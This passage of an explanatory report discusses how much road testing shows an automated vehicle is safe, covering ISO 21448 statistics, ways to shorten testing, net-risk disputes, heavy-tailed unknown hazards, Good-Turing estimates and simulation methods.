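A pass at 95% confidence means that a system no better than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. The 5% figure depends on the Poisson assumption, which fails if events have a common cause, such as the misleading road sign. A test fleet that never drives past that sign could complete the whole distance without an event.

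### Why an event or a redesign restarts the test

Betschinske and colleagues explain that a developer must fix the distance and the number of permitted events in advance and may not extend a failed test, because extending it raises the chance of passing an unsafe system above 5%. For example, a developer might plan to drive 300 million miles, have one event, and continue to 474 million miles, where the table allows one event. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of finishing the first 300 million miles without an event, and a 2.6% chance of having one event there and none in the next 174 million. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, and every further extension would increase it.

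Starting a new test with an unchanged system has a similar problem. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

If the developer repairs the system after an event, the miles before the repair were driven by a different system. Even a small software change can alter behaviour in situations the old version handled well. The developer could argue that a particular change cannot have made anything worse, but this argument is hard to make for a learned component, because retraining may change its response to any image.

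Replaying recorded sensor data can reduce the amount of road testing, and Betschinske and colleagues describe it as common industry practice. The new software processes recordings from an earlier drive, and the developer checks whether it would have braked. A developer that has validated the replay and changed only software does not need to road-test each version separately during development. Moving a camera or replacing a radar makes the old recordings less useful, because the new setup would have recorded something different. Replay also suits emergency braking better than a robotaxi, because if the new software had chosen another lane, the recording could not show how the surrounding drivers would have responded.

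### How much confidence is enough

ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but sets no minimum confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard uses 67% confidence in its example. With a criterion of one event per 100 million miles, 67% confidence would require about 111 million miles without an event, 95% would require 300 million, and 99% would require 461 million.

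At 67% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has a one-in-three chance of passing. A developer may find this hard to defend if the event is a death. It is easier to defend for unwanted braking, which usually hurts nobody.

Betschinske and colleagues write that going from 67% to 99% confidence multiplies the test distance by 4.6. This appears to be a small error, because the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.33), or about 4.2. A factor of 4.6 would be correct for a starting point of about 63%, the confidence a developer reaches by driving exactly the average distance between events. Betschinske and colleagues are still right that a developer can cut the test distance to less than a quarter just by choosing a lower confidence level, and they warn that others may see this as negligence without a good justification.

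### Separating hazardous behaviour from harm

Most unwanted braking harms nobody, so a developer can permit it more often than injuries. Annex C expresses this as a product:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

A_H is again the acceptable rate of harm, and R_HB is the corresponding rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB), for *exposure*, is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could cause harm, for example with another vehicle close behind. P(C|E), for *controllability*, is the probability that nobody averts the harm. P(S|C), for *severity*, is the probability that the outcome reaches the severity named in the criterion.

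Suppose a car sometimes brakes without cause, and the developer accepts one resulting injury per 100 million km. Another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, and 20% of the resulting collisions injure someone. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.002 chance of injury each time the car brakes without cause, so the car may do so at most once every 200,000 km. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 600,000 km of driving without such braking. Testing directly for injuries would require about 300 million km without one.

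The reduction in test distance depends on the three probabilities. If the misleading signs stand mostly on busy roads, where a vehicle is close behind half the time, the correct test distance is 3 million km. A developer who used the average of 10% would stop testing after 600,000 km.

Putze and colleagues found three faults in ISO's formula. The first concerns how the probabilities depend on one another. The severity of a rear-end collision depends on how hard the front car braked as well as on whether the driver behind lost control, so the last factor should be P(S|C,E,HB), the probability of severe harm given everything that came before.

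The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues give the example of a truck with plates of ice on its roof. An automated car behind it may fail to notice the ice and drive too close, or notice the ice as it falls and swerve badly. Either mistake can end with the ice hitting the car. If the developer assigns each behaviour the full permitted injury rate, the car could cause twice as many injuries as the criterion allows.

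Finally, ISO's example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities from field data. For an automated vehicle, these probabilities depend partly on the vehicle itself. A car that mostly uses motorways will follow more trucks than one that takes side streets, so data from human drivers may not apply to it. The developer therefore needs to validate each probability separately, or at least justify not doing so.

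The correction that Putze and colleagues propose adds up all combinations of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to a harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T).

The right-hand side is an upper limit because it may count the same harm twice when several causes coincide. A later presentation, *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023), compared three ways of estimating these terms. A test track or a simulation can show how the car responds to falling ice, and traffic data can show how often another vehicle is in the next lane. In Putze's comparison, none of the three can supply P(T), the frequency of the triggering condition.

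The corrected formula also leaves out unknown scenarios, because its sum covers only combinations that the developer has identified. Putze and colleagues state that they assume harm arises in no other way. Suppose the identified combinations account for 80% of the permitted rate of harm, and combinations nobody has thought of account for another 80%. The calculation would show a 20% margin, although the true risk would be 60% above the limit. A rate measured on the road includes harm from unidentified causes, but the more finely a developer breaks the risk down by cause, the more the result depends on the list of causes being complete.

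### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance. They rated each method on four criteria: whether the saving can be calculated, how much the method threatens the validity of the result, whether it still lacks pieces needed for practical use, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. Continental funded the work, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements.

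| Approach | How it could save distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that harms nobody | The probabilities may depend on the system |
| Decompose the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent precursor | Data from older systems may not transfer |
| Use redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | The channels may share a weakness |
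| Lower the required certainty | Accepts a larger risk of error | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Allows a decision at any point, even after events | The guarantee fails if the hypotheses are badly chosen |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge to the test data | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| Choose demanding routes | Produces hazardous behaviour sooner | Results need correcting for the unusual routes |
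| Extrapolate from near misses | Uses more of the recorded data | Depends on how one measures a near miss |
| Replay recorded drives | Avoids driving again | Recordings may not fit new hardware |
| Test selected scenarios | Concentrates on relevant situations | No accepted measure of sufficient coverage |

Dividing a hazardous behaviour into steps and measuring each one may do little to reduce the test driving needed. Before an emergency-braking system brakes without cause, it must falsely predict a collision. Suppose it does so once every 10,000 km, and one in 1,000 of these false predictions leads to braking. The developer can measure the rate of false predictions after a fairly short drive. But to show at 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 leads to braking, the developer needs about 3,000 false predictions without any braking. At one per 10,000 km, collecting them takes 30 million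 km, the same distance as testing the rate of false braking directly. The method reduces the driving needed only if the developer can take the false predictions from older recordings and show that those recordings are representative of the new system.

In theory, redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed. To support a joint rate of one missed obstacle in a million, the developer can test each of two independent channels against a rate of one in 1,000. If both channels perform poorly in the same conditions, such as low sun, the developer can account for this statistically but must know how strongly their failures are correlated.

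Bayesian statistics can shorten the test without adding any knowledge. The developer starts with a probability distribution for the unknown event rate, called the *prior*, and updates it with test results. If the prior is flat, meaning that all rates are equally plausible at the start, the required distance is the same 300 million miles as before. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts relatively more weight on rates near zero, which reduces the distance to 192 million miles without an event. This is 36% less, although both priors are supposed to represent ignorance. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge.

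Sequential testing lets the developer check the evidence continuously without having to start again after every event. But it rarely shortens the test in the best case, a drive without events. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the sequential test can be shorter than the ordinary one in this case only if the developer accepts a chance of about 92% or more of rejecting a system that meets the stricter target.

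Betschinske and colleagues consider extrapolation from near misses very promising. The developer records how close the car came to a collision or to braking wrongly, then uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often either would happen. In studies they cite, this needed much less driving than the standard test and gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. The method works best if serious failures are more extreme versions of common ones. A camera that detects every adult but not children in yellow raincoats might produce no near misses before it fails.

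Many researchers support testing selected scenarios instead of driving long distances. But tests at 30 and 50 km/h show how a car will behave at 40 km/h only if its behaviour changes smoothly between those speeds, and Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this is not generally true. They conclude that no approach has both broad acceptance and complete rules for its use, and that none can fully replace road testing.

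How much road testing higher levels of automation need remains unsettled. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a related document on automated driving, suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world driving as a current Level 2 system. At Level 3, however, the driver no longer watches the road to catch the system's mistakes. Betschinske and colleagues note that the derivation used for Level 2 systems would require an impossibly long test at higher levels. The draft's suggestion is practical, but it can only work if other evidence compensates for the limited road testing.

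### What an average rate can hide

A long enough test may still measure the wrong thing. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, criticise criteria based on average crash rates that ignore the ODD and the characteristics of drivers. They also object that a distance alone sets no minimum requirement for the scenarios the car must encounter. In principle, a developer could complete 300 million miles almost entirely on quiet motorways, though ISO's requirement to cover the relevant scenarios should prevent this.

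Suppose human drivers have 10,000 crashes over some distance. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary and 100 belong to a rare class, such as collisions with people in wheelchairs. Over the same distance, an automated fleet has 30% fewer ordinary crashes and twice as many rare ones. Its total is 6,930 ordinary crashes plus 200 rare ones, or 7,130, which is about 71% of the human figure. The fleet therefore passes any test that requires it to be at least as safe overall as human drivers.

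ISO 21448's separate criteria for each hazardous behaviour do not distinguish rare crashes from ordinary ones if both involve the same behaviour. For example, braking late for a wheelchair user and braking late for a pedestrian may both count towards the same rate.

The separate check in Clause 7 also covers other road users. Putze and colleagues quote the 2022 edition as requiring "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Until the developer notices the problem with wheelchairs, however, only the overall rate can prevent the vehicle's release.

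Measuring the rare class separately would take much longer. If crashes of all kinds occur once per million miles, a developer can test that rate by driving 3 million miles without a crash. A class that makes up 1% of crashes occurs once per 100 million miles, so testing its rate takes 300 million miles without a crash of that class. The developer would also have to choose the class in advance.

### The dispute over net risk

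One argument for accepting a vehicle that increases the harm to some people is that it reduces total harm. In the example above, the automated fleet has 2,870 fewer crashes. If the crashes are equally severe, a regulator that kept the fleet off the road because of the 100 additional rare ones would allow many more people to be hurt. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a related position in 2017, holding that approval is justifiable only if automated systems can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that some unavoidable risk is then acceptable. Koopman and Widen also cite a report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that vehicles only 10% safer than human drivers should be deployed because any delay would lead to more deaths.

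A limit on the total also covers every crash, including kinds that nobody foresaw. Separate limits for many classes of crash would raise false alarms. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 100 classes, about five would look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level.

Koopman and Widen call a positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient". One of their objections is that nobody can measure it when a company has to decide whether to deploy. When they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths. Companies can compare minor crashes sooner, but the rate of minor crashes may be a poor guide to the rate of fatal ones. The article *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that a software update can undo a positive balance that a company has already demonstrated.

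The human benchmark is also hard to define. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. An automated car that used only the safest roads could have half the state's average death rate and still be more dangerous than the human drivers around it. The benchmark also depends on the age of the vehicles being compared. If emergency braking reduced crashes by 30% and automated steering then increased them by 11%, the increase Goodall estimated for early users of one automation feature, the car would still crash about 22% less than an older car without either feature. But its owner would be safer with the automated steering switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

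Careful statistics could overcome much of this. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo want better data sources and better reporting, and note that public crash reports lack the distances driven. They describe retrospective comparisons as one key component in building a scientific consensus on safety, a more modest claim than the one Koopman and Widen criticize.

The objection about fairness would remain even with better data. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants and kills 100 additional pedestrians. The pedestrians bear a new risk, while the car occupants get the benefit. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before,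 even if total harm falls.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a manufacturer should be accountable for negligent driving by a computer, however safe its fleet is on average. A court does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone because that driver has prevented other deaths. Such accountability would give victims a remedy and manufacturers an incentive to prevent such driving, but it would apply only after a crash.

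In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose changing what counts as safe. They argue that current standards emphasise reducing risks from specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles that a human supervises. In slides from the same year, Koopman (2024) defines risk to include the probability of a "pattern of losses" as well as of a single loss. Under this definition, repeated crashes of the same avoidable kind could be unacceptable even if they were too few to affect the average. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman describes the aim as satisfying several constraints at once rather than minimising net risk at low cost.

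The constraints are stronger than a limit on the total only for groups and patterns that somebody has identified. A developer can set a separate limit for children near school buses and test the car against it, but cannot write such a limit before release for a danger that nobody has identified. The total would include crashes from that danger, but a few of them would barely change it. Someone has to examine individual crashes to find what they have in common, and by then people may already have been hurt.

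## What test driving can show about hazards not yet met

Test driving can reveal an unidentified hazard only if a test vehicle happens to meet it. Suppose a hazard occurs at an average rate of p per mile, and encounters follow a Poisson distribution, as in ISO's braking example. The probability that a fleet meets the hazard at least once in T miles is

1 − e^(−pT).

A fleet that drives a billion miles has a 99.995% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs on average once per 100 million miles. The chance is 63% if the hazard occurs once per billion miles, 9.5% if it occurs once per 10 billion and 1% if it occurs once per 100 billion. When a hazard's rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven is much less than one, that product is almost exactly the chance of meeting it, so a hazard that is ten times rarer is ten times less likely to appear. Severity does not affect the chance, so the fleet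 is as likely to meet a hazard that would kill 100 people as an equally rare one that would dent a bumper.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) assumed one critical mishap per 100 million miles and a test covering ten times that distance, or a billion miles. He equated this to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

A single hazard that occurs once per 100 billion miles usually poses little risk, but there may be so many such hazards that their combined risk is significant.

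### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

Koopman illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary cars. Each has one "surprise" per million miles, meaning a safety-relevant event of a kind the developer's analysis had not covered. One car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise and the other to 100,000. The table shows what a billion miles of testing would reveal about each car, on average.

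| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles per surprise of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | practically all 100 | 995 |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | practically no surprises left | 1.01 million |

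If there are 100 kinds of problem, the developer sees each one about ten times and can repair them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developer sees only about 1% of them. It may repair 995 problems, ten times as many as in the first case, but the car will still have a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Halving the rate of surprises in this way would take about 69 billion miles of test driving.

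The calculation favours the developer because it assumes that every repair works and causes no new problem. In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that additional training may fail to correct the behaviour it was meant to correct.

The hazards of the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise have a heavy tail. Whether the hazards of real driving do too is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Faults in ordinary software can also have a heavy tail. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing one of them makes almost no difference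 to reliability.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if unknown hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, the search for them under ISO 21448 might never reach its goal at an affordable cost. Meanwhile, it adds, all the evidence from known hazards could support the conclusion that the car is safe enough to deploy. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may not be enough, and that the vehicle needs a way to detect when it has met something new.

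### Estimating the rate of unseen kinds

The two cars have the same surprise rate at the start, but their test records differ. Nearly every surprise is a repeat of an earlier one for the car with 100 kinds, while hardly any is for the car with 100,000.

The *Good-Turing estimate* turns this difference into a number. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet recorded. For test driving, the estimate is

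rate of unseen kinds ≈ N₁ / T,

where N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in T miles.

The formula follows from the Poisson distribution. If kind i occurs at a rate of pᵢ per mile, the probability that it appears exactly once in T miles is pᵢT × e^(−pᵢT). Dividing by T gives pᵢ × e^(−pᵢT), which is the rate of that kind multiplied by the probability that the fleet has not met it in those miles. Summed over all kinds, this means that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by T, equals the expected rate of encounters with unseen kinds. The developer doesn't have to know how many kinds there are, because the result holds for any number.

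Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a more intuitive explanation. If we remove each event from the record in turn, its kind is missing from the remaining events exactly when that kind appears only once in the full record. The removed event would then have been of a new kind to somebody who had seen only the rest.

With 100,000 kinds, N₁ is about 990, so the estimate is 0.99 new surprises per million miles, which matches the true rate after the repairs. With 100 kinds, N₁ averages 0.05, so in about 95% of such tests no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. The developer can therefore tell the two cars apart without listing any unknown hazards.

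Undiscovered kinds of hazard can remain even when the estimate is zero. If each is much rarer than once per billion miles, their combined rate could still be up to about three per billion miles at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a test without failures.

The estimate is also unstable when the record is short. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which 15 answers from a language model fall into six groups by meaning. Three of the groups contain a single answer, so the estimated chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. One more single-answer group would have raised it to 27%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when it rests on fragile counts. In 360 experiments on artificial data and collections of text, the correction made estimates more stable, mainly for small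 samples with heavy tails.

Developers who keep checking the estimate and stop testing as soon as it is low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the probability of an unseen kind of failure that remains valid however often developers check it. They explain that the limit has to depend on the failures observed, and not only on the length of the test, because for any length fixed in advance, some distribution has a tail so heavy that the test would leave almost everything undiscovered. They tried the method on records of software-writing agents, where their limits were tighter than those of simpler Good-Turing methods, but not on vehicles.

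### The arrival rate of surprises

A simpler measure is how often new surprises appear as testing goes on. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) traces this idea to software reliability growth modelling, which engineers have used for more than 40 years. Each week, a team tests a program, fixes the new bugs it finds and plots their number. It then fits a curve and extrapolates to estimate how many bugs further testing would find.

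The method clearly distinguishes Koopman's cars. With 100 kinds of hazard, the fleet meets about 99 new kinds in the first 500 million miles and, on average, fewer than one in the next 500 million. With 100,000 kinds, it meets about 499 new ones in the first half of the test and 496 in the second.

The arrival rate has a practical advantage over the Good-Turing estimate because it needs only the first appearance of each kind of surprise, not a record of repeats. If a developer repairs each problem as soon as it appears and stops recording the situation that caused it, every kind will appear exactly once in the log. For the car with 100 kinds, the Good-Turing formula would then give one new surprise per 10 million miles, although practically none remain. The developer can avoid this error by continuing to log the situation after the repair.

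*Surprise Metrics* recommends counting only surprises that reveal gaps in the requirements or in the description of the ODD, and excluding ordinary software bugs. The rate of these surprises can then serve as a safety performance indicator of the kind UL 4600 uses. If surprises still occur every hour during testing, the developer should expect them about as often after deployment.

Most attempts to apply growth models to driving use *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) used a three-parameter growth curve, fitted to Californian records from December 2017 to November 2019 (mainly Waymo's), to plan further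 tests.

In a review of this work, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that growth models cannot be trusted in advance, are especially problematic for highly reliable software and occasionally produce seriously wrong predictions. A very safe car has few recent events to fit a curve to, so the prediction depends largely on which curve is chosen.

Disengagements are also an imperfect record of surprises. Their number may fall because the car improves or because safety drivers come to trust it and intervene less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that a safety argument based on disengagements must account for how the learned functions, the drivers' supervision and the car's safety subsystems change together.

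### What the estimates assume

Both measures assume that future driving will resemble the test. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need ten years to cover a billion miles. If the developer updated the software weekly, each version would cover only about 2 million miles and produce about two surprises, far too few for a Good-Turing estimate.

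A reliability growth model can add some confidence in a new version of the software. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability does not have to improve with every release, so each version still needs some road testing. A reply in the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong but defends calculating with it, because a claim that lacks sufficient evidence under that assumption is certainly too optimistic when conditions change.

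The estimates also depend on somebody noticing the surprises. Suppose safety drivers and engineers notice only one occurrence in ten on the car with 100 kinds of surprise. In a billion miles they would notice each kind once on average, and would never notice about 37 of them. Those 37 kinds would cause a surprise every 2.7 million miles, but the Good-Turing estimate would be one per 27 million miles, because it measures only how often people will notice something new. If a camera fails to detect a child on the pavement and the car drives past without incident, the log may contain no record of the failure. *Surprise Metrics* therefore calls for investigating near misses and any odd behaviour, however harmless it looked.

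The most awkward assumption is that the developer can count kinds consistently. Suppose the developer of the car with 100,000 kinds sorts them into 100 groups of 1,000. Each group appears about ten times in a billion miles, hardly any group appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to almost zero. The record looks like that of the car with 100 kinds, although the car is as dangerous as before. If the developer instead describes every event in full detail, the estimate rises until it implies that every future surprise will be new.

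The grouping would be justified if one repair solved all 1,000 problems in a group. Li and colleagues allow for a similar definition, in which a failure counts as new if the developer's existing countermeasures would not address it. If a kind is a set of hazards that one repair fixes, the heaviness of the tail depends partly on the car. Many rare hazards become a single kind if a component learns from one child in a yellow raincoat to recognise people in all sorts of unusual clothing, but they remain separate if it learns only about yellow raincoats. The developer can find out how much the component has learned only by testing it after the repair on situations it did not train on.

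### Measuring the completeness of driving data

Nobody appears to have published a Good-Turing estimate for driving data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to machine-learning systems in general by estimating how much of a system's future use will fall into conditions with too few examples in the data, rather than conditions with none. Researchers have mostly used other measures for traffic.

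The *coupon collector's problem* asks how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a series. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied it to drone recordings of German motorways in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes, with up to nine vehicles each, into a fixed number of categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenes a dataset would need for a 95% chance of containing every category, including the imaginary one.

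| Frequency of the imaginary category | Scenes needed with 64 categories | Scenes needed with 128 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 |

In the top row, doubling the number of categories multiplies the data requirement by almost eight, probably because the finer division created at least one category with a share of about 1 in 10,000, or roughly one of the 9,841 scenes in the training data. In the bottom row, the imaginary category is so rare that it alone determines the result. The failure-free formula gives the same figure, about 300,000, for an event with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations, but their precision target would have required trillions.

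They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Using fewer categories makes the dataset look complete sooner but groups dissimilar scenes together. The categories also describe only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a metal road sign or low sun would not produce a new category.

"Complete" here means that the data probably contain every category more common than the chosen frequency. It does not limit the combined frequency of rarer categories. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles would be enough to find, with about 95% confidence, any kind that occurred once per 300 million miles. Every kind in that example is rarer, so the fleet could pass a completeness test with 99% of the risk still undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal this because it estimates the combined frequency of the kinds not yet seen.

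Coverage measures have a similar limitation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) measures separately whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover everything in the driving data. It measures ODD coverage by attaching tags to scenarios, such as "actor at left" for a cut-in, and coverage is full when every tag appears with every category of scenario. Roßberg and colleagues object that this approach cannot detect a scenario for which nobody has written a tag. Zhao and colleagues also note that a developer can reach 100% coverage and still not know the probability of a crash per mile.

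### Rare failures with many victims

Test driving can show that surprises are rare without showing that they do little harm. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once per 100 billion miles and kills 100 people each time, perhaps when a car stops on a railway crossing and derails a crowded train. On average, it adds one death per billion miles. American traffic kills about 13.5 people per billion miles, at the average rate Koopman and Widen give. Fourteen kinds of failure, each this rare and this deadly, would together kill slightly more people per mile than human drivers do, but a billion-mile test would have an 87% chance of encountering none of them.

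The developer has to multiply a limit on frequency by the largest number of people one event could kill to get a limit on deaths. If no kind of surprise has appeared exactly once in a billion miles, the developer may be able to claim that new surprises will occur at most three times per billion miles. If each can kill only one person, the limit is three deaths per billion miles, well below the human rate. If an event can kill 100 people, the limit is 300 deaths per billion miles, or about 22 times the human rate. The true figure may be far lower, but the developer would need other evidence to show that, such as an analysis of what the car could do at a railway crossing.

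Other industries also face this problem. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* describes a curve on which analysts plot possible chemical accidents by probability and number of deaths. More severe accidents are usually less likely, and the extreme end of the curve contains events that have never happened. Those events can still account for most of the expected deaths if severity rises faster than probability falls.

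In a fleet, one cause can affect many vehicles. Koopman urges robotaxi companies to plan for incidents such as a power cut, when many cars could need help from remote staff at the same time. Miles driven are a poor measure of experience with such incidents, because a fleet of 10,000 cars covers distance a thousand times faster than a fleet of ten in the same city but goes through no more power cuts.

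### The curse of rarity

Rare events make training difficult as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare that most data contain little information about them. Developers therefore need much more data as these events become rarer.

Their argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, estimates how a small change to the network's parameters would affect the average loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. This estimate is the *gradient*. Suppose one scene in a million is critical for safety and a batch contains 1,000 scenes. Then about 999 out of 1,000 batches contain no critical scene, but every batch changes the network.

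Liu and Feng assume that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the safety-relevant gradient on average, although each one shifts it slightly. They compare an estimate that uses every scene with one that sets the contribution of ordinary scenes to zero. Both are correct on average, but if the size of a scene's contribution does not depend on whether the scene is critical, the estimate from all scenes has at least 1/ρ times the variance, where ρ is the share of critical scenes. If one scene in a million is critical, a developer would need at least a million times as many scenes for the same precision.

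In frequency-weighted training, a rare scenario's contribution is therefore small and hard to distinguish from random variation. Liu and Feng's assumption about the size of the contributions is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still largely random, so the factor of a million may not hold later.

One remedy is to train only on critical scenes, which requires identifying them first. According to Liu and Feng, crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses in which the car did the right thing. A scene with an unidentified hazard may look ordinary, in which case a filter for critical scenes would discard it.

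### Accelerated and simulated testing

Developers can also use *importance sampling*, in which a simulator produces dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and engineers give each result less weight to compensate. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once per 100,000 miles on the road, and a simulator makes it 1,000 times as frequent. A million simulated miles then contain 10,000 cut-ins, and the car crashes in 20 of them. Dividing the 20 crashes by 1,000 to correct for the added frequency gives 0.02 crashes per million miles, or one per 50 million miles. Encountering 10,000 such cut-ins on the road would have taken a billion miles.

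Another method, *importance splitting*, follows simulated drives that are becoming dangerous. When two cars come within a certain distance, for instance, the simulator copies the situation several times and continues each copy differently. It drops the drives that stay safe. The engineers estimate the probability of a crash by multiplying a series of larger probabilities, each of which takes far fewer runs to measure.

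Importance sampling becomes harder as the number of factors grows. If 20 independent conditions, such as glare or a wet road, are each present in 1% of real driving, about 82% of situations on the road contain none of them. If engineers raise each condition to 50% in the simulator, only about one run in a million contains none. That run needs a weight of more than 800,000 to represent most of real driving, so the overall result depends heavily on whether it happens to occur. Liu and Feng cite work showing that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and say this is why most such tests had covered only simple scenarios.

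Three years later, Zhao and colleagues still found that statistical studies of scenario tests typically covered particular scenarios, such as lane changes, rather than the whole ODD. They also questioned whether testing selected scenarios always improves safety more than accumulating miles does. In their model, a car has one fault that occurs in only one type of scenario, and the developer divides a fixed number of tests equally among all scenario types.

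Suppose there are 100 types of scenario and 10,000 tests, and a fault causes a failure in 1% of the situations of one type. Dividing the tests equally among the types gives that type 100 tests and a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, a random sample of 10,000 road situations would include it only about ten times and have about a 10% chance of finding the fault, so selected scenarios are better in this case. But if the type makes up 10% of driving, the random sample would include it about 1,000 times and would almost certainly expose the fault.

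The model assumes that the relevant type is on the developer's list. Koopman's slides say that closed-course testing "only tests things you have thought of", and they say the same of simulation.

A simulated car also has to fail as often as the real one does on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose to certify this by comparing simulated and real results, and give an example with invented data. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but they reach only 83%. After they improve the simulator, it meets the 95% target. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, allow for the permitted difference of 2 points, and conclude with 90% confidence that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

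The 500 road scenarios alone would have given a narrower range at the same confidence, from about 2.1% to 4.7%. The engineers can reduce the allowance of 2 percentage points only with a better simulator and enough real driving to prove that it is better, not by running more simulations. The near misses in the example occur in about 3% of scenarios, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not work when failures are very rare.

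## How UL 4600 requires an argument about unknowns

Test drives, simulations and engineering analysis each supply only part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe. UL 4600 requires the developer to combine this evidence in a safety case and explain why it justifies letting the vehicle drive without supervision. The standard gives "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case" (quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025).

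UL 4600 lets the developer choose how to design the vehicle. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls the standard "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the design process, and UL's *Intent and key principles* adds that the standard does not require any specific technology. A robotaxi without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could therefore conform if its developer can argue convincingly that the vehicle is safe without it.

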